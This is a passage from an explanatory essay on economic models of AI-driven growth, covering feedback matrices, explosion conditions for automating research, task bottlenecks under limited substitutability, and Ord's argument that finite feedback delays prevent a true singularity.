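| To software | 0 | 0.5 |
| To chips | 2.5 | 0 |

Multiplying the matrix by a list of growth rates gives the growth rates that the fields can sustain in one another. For some mixes of growth rates, the multiplication scales every rate by the same factor, called an eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is the spectral radius, which measures the combined strength of all the loops. When two fields help each other but not themselves, the spectral radius is the square root of the loop strength, so here it is √(0.5 × 2.5), or about 1.12. With spillovers of 0.4, it is about 0.89.

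Cunningham and colleagues credit Davidson and colleagues with the general result, which has three cases. The result holds when outside inputs such as human labour are constant and every field helps every other, at least indirectly.

- If the spectral radius is below 1, all fields keep advancing, but only as powers of time, and growth rates fall towards zero.
- If it equals 1, the fields settle into balanced growth without any growth in outside inputs.
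- If it is above 1, all the fields accelerate together and the model has a singularity.

The proof that one number is enough starts with how each field's growth rate changes. If gi is the growth rate of field i, its proportional rate of change is the sum of the help from all fields, φij × gj, minus the drag from its own progress, βi × gi. Some fields may be speeding up while others slow down, so the proof combines their growth rates into a geometric mean, G, with weights that come from the matrix. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices without negative entries, guarantees that positive weights exist for which the weighted total of the help is exactly the spectral radius times the weighted total of the drag.

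If the spectral radius is above 1, total help therefore always exceeds total drag. The excess is at least proportional to G, so dG/dt is at least some constant times G². That is the one-field equation with an exponent of 2, so G reaches infinity at a finite date. If the spectral radius is below 1, the same argument with the sign reversed shows that G falls at least as fast as 1/t, as the growth rate of a power of time does. At exactly 1, help and drag cancel and G stays constant.

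Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) state the test differently in their April slides, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*. They put the exponents of the equations directly into a matrix, with 1 − βS and 1 − βH on the diagonal, and check whether it has an eigenvalue above 1. For the two examples, the largest eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.97 and 1.04, compared with 0.89 and 1.12 for the feedback matrix. The numbers differ because the slides do not divide by diminishing returns, but both eigenvalues cross 1 at the same point.

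The matrix includes loops that are easy to miss when looking at fields in pairs. Suppose chips help robotics, robotics helps materials science, and materials science helps chips. No two of these fields help each other directly, but all three form a loop whose strength is the product of the three entries. Loops that share a field also reinforce each other. Suppose software has one loop with chips and another with robotics, each with a strength of 0.6. Each loop alone is well below the threshold, but their combined strength of 1.2 is above it, because growth in software feeds back through both chips and robotics.

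Feedback loops too weak to produce a singularity could still change an economy enormously. Suppose that a growing number of human researchers would by itself sustain growth of 2 percent a year, and that each pass through the loops adds half the previous amount. The total is then 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 percent. If each pass adds 90 percent of the previous amount, the total is 20 percent. Growth stays exponential below the threshold, but its rate rises without limit as the spectral radius approaches 1.

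### Help in one direction

If AI speeds up biology but biology does not speed up AI, the threshold does not move. The equation for AI does not contain the level of biology, so whether AI reaches a singularity still depends on AI's own exponents. The strength of a loop between the two fields is the product of their two entries in the feedback matrix. The entry for biology's help to AI is zero, so the loop's strength is zero however large the other entry is.

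Biology still grows faster because of AI. With a spillover of 0.5 and diminishing returns of 1, steady AI growth of 10 percent a year sustains growth of 5 percent a year in biology. But biology's growth rate stays constant unless AI's growth rate rises for some other reason.

Biology can stay finite even when AI reaches a singularity. Take the earlier hyperbolic path A(t) = 10/(10 − t) and let biology obey dB/dt = A^0.5, starting from B = 1. When A becomes infinite, B has reached 21, compared with 11 if AI had made no progress. The growth rate of B also becomes infinite at t = 10, but so briefly that the total gain is finite. With a spillover of 1 or more instead of 0.5, B would have gone to infinity too. The three cases for the spectral radius therefore need their proviso about indirect help. Without it, a spectral radius above 1 guarantees only that some field explodes, not that all of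 them do.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same logic within AI. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. In the simplest version of their model, better algorithms improve broad capabilities, but broad capabilities do not improve algorithms, so they do not appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate without a similar acceleration in economic output. They call this division a strong simplification, because methods that an AI system discovers while optimising a narrow benchmark may be useful elsewhere.

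A field can also be part of a feedback loop without directly affecting AI research. If medical discoveries raise incomes, and some of that income pays for more computing power, biology speeds up AI indirectly. A model that accounts for such effects has to include the economy that pays for research.

### Output that pays for research

Economists usually write total output as Y = A K^α L^(1−α). K is capital (such as machines and buildings), L is labour, and A is now the general level of technology outside software and chips. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one percent. Under competition, α equals capital's share of income and 1 − α equals labour's share.

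If a fixed fraction of output goes into new capital, and if capital also does some of the research, then with constant labour and all constants set to 1,

dK/dt = A K^α

dA/dt = A^(1−βA) K^φA

These equations have the same form as those for software and chips. Capital behaves like a field with diminishing returns of 1 − α, because the thousandth machine adds less to output than the first when the number of workers is fixed. Technology helps capital with an exponent of 1, and capital helps technology with an exponent of φA. The condition for a singularity is therefore

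φA > βA × (1 − α)

Jones gives a slightly more general version, in which a one percent gain in technology directly raises output by σ percent. If α, βA and φA are all one half, the loop has a strength of 2σ, so σ must be above one half for growth to become explosive. Jones's version also lets capital wear out, but this doesn't affect the threshold, because wear removes a fixed percentage of the capital stock each year, which eventually becomes negligible compared with an explosive growth rate.

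An economy without AI labour falls far short of the condition. With the rough values in the 2025 slides, φA is 0.1 and the right-hand side is about 2, so the loop has only about a twentieth of the required strength. One reason is that people do most of the research, and higher output does not add people in the way that it adds machines.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that Y in this loop can stand for the revenue of a single AI company as well as the output of a whole country. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models better. This loop could speed up AI before AI has any visible effect on national output. Part of it works even without better algorithms, because more revenue can pay for larger training runs, which raise capabilities and therefore revenue. Cunningham and colleagues count five more elasticities that would have to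 be estimated to include these loops, among them the response of output to AI capabilities.

### How automation creates the coupling

In Davidson and colleagues' model, AI labour can replace human labour in a fraction f of the tasks in each sector. Call the amount of AI labour Z. The effective labour in a sector is then

L^(1−f) Z^f

With f = 0, effective labour equals the number of people. With f = 0.2, doubling Z raises effective labour by about 15 percent. Automation has moved part of the exponent from an input that is fixed, or grows only with population, to one that technology and investment can increase.

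The same step creates the spillovers between fields. Putting effective labour into Jones's research equation gives, for software,

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−βS) Z^(fS λS)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the constant contains the fixed number of human researchers. Chips and general technology have equations of the same form. AI labour is the product of three quantities:

Z = software (S) × quality of chips (H) × number of chips

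Better chips therefore mean more AI labour, which speeds up software research. In the two-field model, φS was a given number, but here the share of research that AI can do determines it. The model in the first section, with L = CA, was the special case in which AI does all software research and the stock of computing power never grows.

Whether a singularity occurs depends on how much additional AI labour an initial one percent increase eventually produces. Returns to research, r, are defined so that one percent more research effort eventually improves a field by r percent. One percent more AI labour raises effective research effort in software by fS percent, so it eventually improves software by fS rS percent. It likewise eventually improves chips by fH rH percent and general technology by fA rA percent.

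It also raises output, Y. Effective labour in production rises by fY percent, which by itself would raise output by (1 − α) fY percent, and the better technology adds fA rA percent. But capital grows along with output and raises it further. If y is the total percentage gain in output, then

y = fA rA + (1 − α) fY + α y

and therefore y = fY + fA rA/(1 − α). If a fixed fraction of output goes to chips, the number of chips that the economy can afford also rises by y percent, apart from the improvement in their quality, which H already counts.

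Software, the quality of chips and the number of chips multiply one another in Z, so their percentage gains add up. The initial one percent brings about a further fS rS + fH rH + y percent, and there is a singularity if this is more than one percent:

fY + fS rS + fH rH + fA rA/(1−α) > 1

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues describe this explosion condition as increasing returns, meaning that a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Besides the automation shares, the condition depends only on the returns to research in each field and labour's share of income.

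### The terms of the condition

The term fY stands for AI labour in ordinary production, the output of which funds more AI labour. It has no r because this route involves no research. If machines did all production tasks, fY would be 1, and the economy would be exactly at the threshold even if people still did all the research. Machines would then build more machines, and output would grow exponentially without more workers. Any automation of research would push the sum above 1. In their review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone may not.

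The term fS rS covers software. If AI does all software research and nothing else, fS is 1 and the others are 0, so the condition is rS > 1, the same as in the one-field model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates how quickly growth would then accelerate. The growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β), so if λ − β is 0.39, software has to double about 8.5 times, or improve about 370-fold, for the growth rate to rise tenfold.

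The term fH rH covers chip quality. The record of chip density shows that research on chips has had unusually high returns, so automating a given share of that research adds several times as much to the sum as automating the same share of production.

The last term, fA rA/(1−α), covers research on everything else, from medicines to farm machinery. Its results raise output, which pays for chips. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for the capital that a richer economy accumulates, and multiplies the contribution by 1.67 when α = 0.4. This term also completes the missing feedback loop between biology and AI, because in this model better biology speeds up AI research by making the economy richer, even though biologists never work on AI. This effect matters for the threshold if AI does some of the biological research.

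Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms it runs on. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more of them. The first two correspond to fS rS and fH rH. Davidson and colleagues treat chips as something bought with output, so chip production is part of fY and has no separate term. The distinction matters because an AI company could automate its software research within its own offices, while automating chip production would involve factories, mines and power plants.

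The 2025 slides open with a claim from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that robotics or the use of AI in medicine and law might take longer, but that automating AI research is "enough" to start intense feedback loops, and that the automated researchers would then solve the remaining problems. In the explosion condition, automating software research alone is enough for a singularity only if rS is above 1. But if rS is lower, very little else may be needed. For illustration, if rS = 0.8 and AI does all software research, the sum is 0.8 and progress slows down. If AI also does 10 percent of production tasks and enough chip research to make fH rH equal to 0.15, the three contributions are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.15. Their sum is 1.05, which is above the threshold of 1, although none of them would reach it alone.

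Loops like the one Aschenbrenner describes are easy to find. Davidson and colleagues give the example of tractors, which help produce more food, so that more people can be fed and some of them design better tractors. They ask why automating agriculture did not cause an explosion. One of their answers is strong diminishing returns, and another is that perhaps automation did put the economy on a path to an explosion, but a slow one. Verbal reasoning alone is not enough to choose between these answers, and it makes it easy to examine only one field at a time. In this model, an explosion could still occur even if software research has r below 1 and no other loop reaches the threshold on its own, because the loops' contributions add up.

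The condition may not describe the real economy, because it treats the automation shares as fixed, although companies choose which tasks to automate and will automate more as AI improves. It also ignores how long each feedback loop takes. A better algorithm can be in use within days, while a chip factory takes years to build, but this difference does not affect whether the threshold is crossed. The slides list construction time among the model's omissions, and Ord argues more generally that singularities are harder to reach than models of this kind suggest.

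The most consequential assumption is in the expression for effective labour, L^(1−f) Z^f. Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas, and it has an elasticity of substitution, θ, of exactly 1. Enough AI labour on the tasks AI can do will therefore always make up for a shortage of people on the tasks it cannot do, no matter how few people there are. With f = 0.2, for instance, each 32-fold increase in Z doubles effective labour, even if the number of people stays the same.

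## The case that slowly improving tasks hold growth back

The expression L^(1−f) Z^f oddly implies that if AI can do 90 percent of research tasks, a laboratory could dismiss nine tenths of its staff and get the same amount of research done with 29 percent more AI labour, even though the AI cannot do any of the tasks left to people. Many economists think that real tasks are harder to substitute for one another than this. If they are hard enough to substitute, the tasks that improve slowly eventually limit overall growth.

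*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2019) starts from an observation by the economist William Baumol. Agriculture and manufacturing have become far more productive, yet their shares of the economy have often shrunk, while many slowly improving services have taken up a growing share. Aghion and his co-authors infer that "what is essential and yet hard to improve" may constrain growth. As machines get better at their own tasks, the remaining tasks matter more. Charles Jones, whose research equation is used above, gives an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026): computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

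### How AI's leverage fades

The elasticity of substitution, θ, measures how readily firms switch between two inputs. If human labour becomes one percent more expensive relative to AI labour, firms use θ percent more AI labour per unit of human labour. At θ = 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Setting θ = 1 gives the Cobb–Douglas form, and when θ is above 1, firms can produce with either input alone.

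Suppose that research consists of many equally important tasks, with AI labour Z spread evenly over a fraction f of them and L people spread evenly over the rest. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula for effective labour E is then

E = [f^(1/θ) Z^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−f)^(1/θ) L^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

For θ = 0.5 this reduces to something much simpler:

1/E = f²/Z + (1−f)²/L

As Z grows, the first term falls towards zero, so E never exceeds L/(1−f)². With f = 0.9, unlimited AI labour gives at most 100 times the effective labour that people would supply alone. For any θ below 1, the ceiling is L/(1−f)^(1/(1−θ)).

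The leverage of AI, η (eta), is the percentage by which effective labour rises when AI labour rises by one percent. If x is the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks, (1−f)/f, then

η = 1/(1 + x^(1/θ) (Z/L)^((1−θ)/θ))

When θ = 1, the ratio Z/L drops out and η equals f at every level of AI labour. When θ is below 1, η falls as AI labour becomes more abundant. The table shows this for θ = 0.5 when AI does 90 percent of the tasks.

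| AI labour per person, Z/L | Leverage, η | Effective labour per person, E/L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 99 |

The first row assumes that people do none of the tasks AI can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that a laboratory with so little AI labour would do better if people shared those tasks with AI. Effective labour per person would then be 2 and η would be 0.5. With nine or more units of AI labour per person, people have no reason to return to those tasks, and the formula holds.

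η replaces f in the explosion condition of the previous section. If f stays fixed while AI labour grows, every term of the sum shrinks towards zero, and growth eventually slows however high the returns to research are. A laboratory could still go through a large acceleration before it reached the ceiling, because a 100-fold increase in effective research labour would make progress ten times faster even with λ = 0.5.

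### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links" and try to measure their effect in the United States. In their model, machines and people can replace each other completely within a task, but the tasks themselves are hard to substitute, with θ = 0.3. A firm automates a task as soon as a machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have.

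Government statistics supplied output, productivity and the shares of income going to labour and capital, but not the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. For each sector, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that already existed at the start of the period and that people could in principle do. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task, decade by decade. On average, these estimates put the machине share of tasks in private business at 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people therefore shrank by about 1.7 percent a year.

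Jones and Tonetti use this rate to work out how much growth automation can explain. Labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per unit of labour adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. As machines take over tasks, the same workforce concentrates on fewer of them. With θ = 0.3, losing 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year raises labour-augmenting productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percent. Automation therefore accounts for all of the growth, which implies that people barely improved at their tasks. Machines improved at theirs at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

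Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had only done the tasks they did in 1950. American business would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional labour and capital don't explain. On this account, most of the benefit came from using good machines for more tasks, and much less from improving them where they were already in use.

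These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, the measured advantage of machines over people would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and the case for automation as the main source of growth would mostly disappear. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and their January draft warned that it was the main weakness in their results.

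The value of θ is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 from a meta-analysis of studies on how easily capital replaces labour, although two recent studies put the figure between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti consider such estimates an upper limit for substitution between tasks, because firms in those studies could also respond to prices by automating more tasks.

Their other evidence is the share of business income that goes to computers, which rose to 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. This fits a θ below 1, where an input that becomes cheap and abundant earns a smaller share. But the drop is surprisingly small. If θ were 0.3 and computers were confined to the same tasks, a hundredfold fall in the price of computing would have cut their share about 25-fold. Either θ is closer to 1 or computers spread to many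 new tasks, and the income share alone is not enough to tell which.

### How slowly growth accelerates

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much richer the economy would become if machines did some of its tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. If those tasks previously accounted for a share s of income, output rises by the factor (1/(1−s))^(θ/(1−θ)). The table applies this formula to software, which accounts for about 2 percent of American output, and to half of all labour, which accounts for about a third and is a rough stand-in for cognitive work.

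| θ | Infinite software | Infinite cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The calculation leaves the replaced workers idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already there, the exponent would be 1/(1−θ) instead of θ/(1−θ). With θ = 0.3, infinite cognitive labour would then raise output by 78 percent instead of 19 percent. The gain would still be finite, but it is a strong assumption that nothing else changes when a third of the economy's work becomes free.

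To make projections over time, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which automation and research feed each other. Research uses up ordinary output, so machines that make production cheaper also make research cheaper. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They assume strong diminishing returns in research (λ = 1 and β = 3, so r is a third) and fit the rest of the model to their historical estimates.

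If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the March 2026 draft, incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. The January draft put the gain at 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. The March draft has three successive gains along the path of 3, 13 and 35 percent, and Jones's slides from May have 4, 15 and 38 percent.

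The projected gains changed modestly between the January and March drafts, but the model crossed the threshold for explosive growth. Φ, which plays the same role in this model as the sum in the explosion condition, fell from above 1 to 0.95. At 0.95 there is no singularity, though with population growth of 1 percent a year the economy would eventually grow at 19 percent a year. Acceleration is slow in both drafts, so the result that weak links delay explosive growth is more robust than the result that they prevent it.

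In the second calibration, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people improve, instead of 3.6. Φ is then 2.06. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This path starts with 4.2 percent growth in 2020, twice the American trend, so it overstates growth so far.

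Growth is even faster in later versions. The blogger Bayesian Investor reports in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that the draft in circulation by July used θ = 0.2 and reached 13 percent growth by 2040 in its fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent, and attributes the disagreement to the speed of automation. Past machines took over tasks one at a time, whereas a system with a general ability to learn can take over many at once. If so, a century of data on single-purpose machines is a poor guide to the next twenty years. The data that Jones and Tonetti use also end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a change. The argument depends on robots reaching human level by about 2030, because much of the work in the economy is physical.

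### Experiments as the slow task in AI research

In AI research, the slow input may be computing power instead of people. Testing new ideas requires chips, and an AI researcher cannot produce more of them by thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a CES combination of thinking and the computing power used for experiments. They assume that AI can do all the thinking while the stock of chips stays fixed.

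If θ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when λ is greater than β, as in the one-field model. If θ is exactly 1, thinking contributes only part of the exponent, so the condition is (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing power. If θ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, so an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes further proportional progress easier. In that case a constant team of human researchers would also have produced an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

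To estimate θ, Whitfill and Wu examined how AI companies had responded to prices. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They measured how strongly research computing power per employee rose as this relative price fell, and obtained θ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, more thinking could easily make up for scarce computing power.

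The second specification counts experiments instead of units of computing power. As the newest models grow, a full-scale experiment needs more computation, so a fixed amount of computing power allows fewer experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

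The two estimates conflict because they measure the price of computing differently. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If the right measure is the price of a unit of computing power, that price fell, and companies shifted spending towards the cheaper input, as they would if computing and labour were good substitutes. If the right measure is the price of a full-scale experiment, that price rose faster than wages, and companies spent a larger share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

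The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they set it at one third of training computing power for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The second specification defines the number of full-scale experiments as research computing power divided by training computing power, so the assumption fixes this number at one third throughout. Training computing power then appears on both sides of the regression. If staff numbers had never changed, the regression would have returned a θ of exactly zero, whatever its true value. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

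When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, their high estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but in their theory a value below 1, unlike one above 1, rules out an explosion for any plausible β.

No better estimates have appeared yet. Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, borrows θ = 0.61 from an economic model by Epoch AI and notes that published estimates of how easily research labour and computing power can substitute for each other range from not at all to easily.

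Even if θ is low, researchers might need less computing power per discovery. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways this could happen, including better extrapolation from small experiments, software that runs experiments with less computing power, and methods that need fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model also allows for extrapolation. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. A one-time gain like this raises the ceiling, but AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests to remove it.

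The ceiling also depends on assuming a fixed stock of chips. In the coupled model of software and chips, computing power also grows, so more experiments become possible. A low θ would then tie the pace of software research to how fast the world adds computing power.

### Whether automation can keep pace

Davidson and colleagues accept that tasks may be hard to substitute, but argue that their threshold still holds if automation keeps pace with AI labour. AI's leverage, η, stays constant if x falls in proportion to (Z/L)^−(1−θ), and declines only if x falls more slowly. With θ = 0.5 and AI labour per person doubling every year, x must fall by about 29 percent a year (a factor of 2^−0.5). If AI did 90 percent of tasks at the start, it would need to do about 99.7 percent ten years later. With Jones and Tonetti's θ of 0.3, x must fall by 38 percent a year.

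This is extremely fast by historical standards. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year in private business and 4.2 percent in the computer industry. But the amount of work that machines could do did not double every year in those decades, so automation did not need to be as fast to keep pace.

The 29 percent applies to each doubling of AI labour, not to each year. In a singularity, doublings come ever faster, so automation has to accelerate too. If AI took over a steady 29 percent of the remaining tasks each year, effective labour could at most double annually in the long run, which is exponential growth rather than a singularity. The reply therefore works only if automation depends on the level of technology, so that each improvement in AI removes a certain percentage of the tasks still left to people.

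Tadepalli builds this dependence into a model of AI research and finds that growth becomes explosive only if two returns to research are both above 1. Efficiency returns measure how much AI labour a given amount of computing power supplies as research accumulates. Capability returns measure how fast the ceiling set by human tasks rises. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks still limit growth, as in the table above. If only capabilities improve, the same AI labour is spread over more tasks, and effective labour can never exceed the total supply, L + Z.

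To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the human share of AI research is shrinking. He starts with time horizons published by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this trend with the distribution of lengths among 96 of METR's test tasks, in which tasks become rarer at a regular rate as they get longer. If work in AI research follows the same distribution, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work still left to people each time the horizon doubles.

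Part of the trend comes from larger training runs, so Tadepalli credits only 46 percent of it to better software. The human share still falls by about 69 percent a year. With θ = 0.61 and the recent growth in research staff, the capability condition requires a fall of only about 28 percent. The central estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07. When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions for an explosion held in 49 percent of the draws. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37 percent, and only the capability condition failed in 7 percent.

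This is the best quantitative support so far for the idea that automation can keep pace. Even with θ set to zero, the central estimate of capability returns stays above 1, falling from 3.45 to about 1.35. The mapping from task lengths to research is a bigger concern than θ. It assumes that length is the only thing that makes a task hard for AI, and that a trend on software and research tests extends to the longest projects, where METR has few measurements or none. Tadepalli also leaves out computing power for experiments, so the estimate does not answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

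### Tasks that machines never take over

The reply of Davidson and colleagues fails if some essential tasks always require people. In that case, x stops falling at a positive value while AI labour keeps growing, and η goes to zero. Tadepalli's formula excludes this case because the human share in it keeps shrinking towards zero. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, effective labour can rise to at most about 1,100 times what people alone would supply when θ = 0.5, and about 150 times when θ = 0.3.

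Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy with such a floor of 3 percent. Growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their own tasks. In another simulation, machines take over every task and growth explodes. If AI continues the historical pattern, the two growth paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. Past growth is therefore almost no evidence about whether a floor exists, and people have to judge that by considering particular tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still be comforting dementia patients at night, rewiring old buildings, running kindergartens and negotiating delicate deals for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth depends on.

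A task that machines never do limits growth only if output cannot rise without it. Professional sport, for example, may always have human players without slowing the production of anything else. Jones and Tonetti rule out such exceptions by assuming a fixed list of tasks, all essential, though new procedures can change how each task is done.

The floor may also differ between sectors. None of the jobs on their list is part of improving an algorithm. AI research could run out of human tasks while the wider economy still had many, and software would then accelerate much more than output. In AI research, the candidates for a permanent floor are decisions such as which hypothesis to test. Time horizons may not capture how hard these decisions are, because they measure how long a task takes a person, and such a decision may take only a minute.

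## The case that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity

If machines do all AI research, so that no task holds it back, and the returns to research, r, are above 1, the one-field model always predicts a singularity. Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that growth could instead be super-exponential but remain finite at every date. The usual equations exclude this because they assume that progress follows a power law and that each improvement speeds up research immediately.

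### A test that does not assume a power law

To drop the first assumption, replace kA^p with any positive function of A:

dA/dt = f(A)

The growth rate is f(A)/A, so growth is super-exponential if this ratio rises without limit as A increases. To find out whether there is also a singularity, Ord adds up the time that the climb takes. At level A, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) units of time, so the climb from A0 to infinity takes

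t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

If the integral is finite, its value is the date at which A becomes infinite. If the integral grows without limit, A eventually passes every level but remains finite at every date.

For f(A) = A^1.001, starting from A0 = 1, the integral of 1/f(A) is exactly 1,000, so there is a singularity at t = 1,000. For f(A) = A log A (with natural logarithms, and A0 above 1), the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. But log(log A) rises so slowly that a path starting at e, about 2.72, passes 10^100 after about 5.4 units of time.

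Substituting u = log A gives A as a function of time. Since du/dt is the proportional growth rate of A, the equation becomes du/dt = u. The logarithm therefore grows exponentially and A grows as a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's preferred equation. The same substitution shows why squaring the logarithm restores the singularity, as Moravec found. The equation dA/dt = A(log A)² becomes du/dt = u², so u grows hyperbolically. The table shows these cases and others that Ord lists, leaving out constants.

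| f(A) | Path of A | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| A | exponential | no |
| A log A | double exponential | no |
| A log A log(log A) | triple exponential | no |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(t* − t)^1000 | yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | yes |

A singularity does not imply especially fast growth before the final moment. In the last row, A is only about 14 when a millionth of a unit of time remains. Starting from A = e, growth at rate A^1.001 reaches about 64,000 at t = 10, barely more than the 60,000 of an ordinary exponential, while growth at rate A log A reaches a number with more than 9,500 digits. A^1.001 does not exceed A log A until A is about 10^3,960, so A log A, which has no singularity, gives faster growth over any range that people could observe.

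Ord argues that A log A looks like a narrow target only to someone who has already assumed a power law. Under that assumption, economists call even exponential growth a knife-edge case, because it requires p to be exactly 1, and A log A may look narrower still. But if A is the number of artificial researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because researchers learn a little from one another, then total progress is proportional to A log A.

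Ord concedes that duplicated effort or ideas getting harder to find could easily upset this balance. If they reduce the exponent on A from 1 to 0.99, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.01) log A. It rises until A reaches about 10^43 and then falls towards zero, so growth is not super-exponential. Ord says the possibility of A log A would be little more than an interesting footnote by itself, and his main argument concerns how long feedback takes.

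### Why a loop of fixed length cannot reach infinity

In dA/dt = f(A), an improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, somebody first has to train the new model or build the new chip. Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. The sound gets louder in steps, because it has to travel back to the microphone before each increase. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, so a continuous equation describes the process well enough, but one round of improvement in AI can take months or years.

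Suppose that each round takes a year and adds A² to the level:

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

If A starts at 1, its yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and so on. The number of digits roughly doubles each year, and after ten years A has 209 digits. The corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², becomes infinite after one year, when the yearly version has only reached 2.

The yearly version never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This holds even for faster-growing functions. If each round adds e^A, then A grows as a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller every year, but it is always finite. The same is true if rounds vary in length but never take less than some minimum time.

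Research projects overlap, of course, and laboratories do not wait for the end of a round before using what they have learned. But overlapping projects do not rescue the singularity if every improvement still takes time to affect research. Ord also considers a continuous equation with a delay, in which progress today depends on the level of technology T units of time ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

During any period of length T, the right-hand side depends only on levels A reached before the period began. Those levels are finite, so A is still finite when the period ends, and the same reasoning applies to the next period.

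A singularity therefore requires feedback loops that keep getting shorter. Ord calls the duration of one trip round the loop the generation time, a term that epidemiologists use for the time between one infection and the next. If T(n) is the generation time of round n, his theorem states that A has a singularity if and only if

- the generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + ... add up to a finite total, and
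- the gains in A, added up over all rounds, have no finite total.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make A infinite. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and A exceeds every level before that date.

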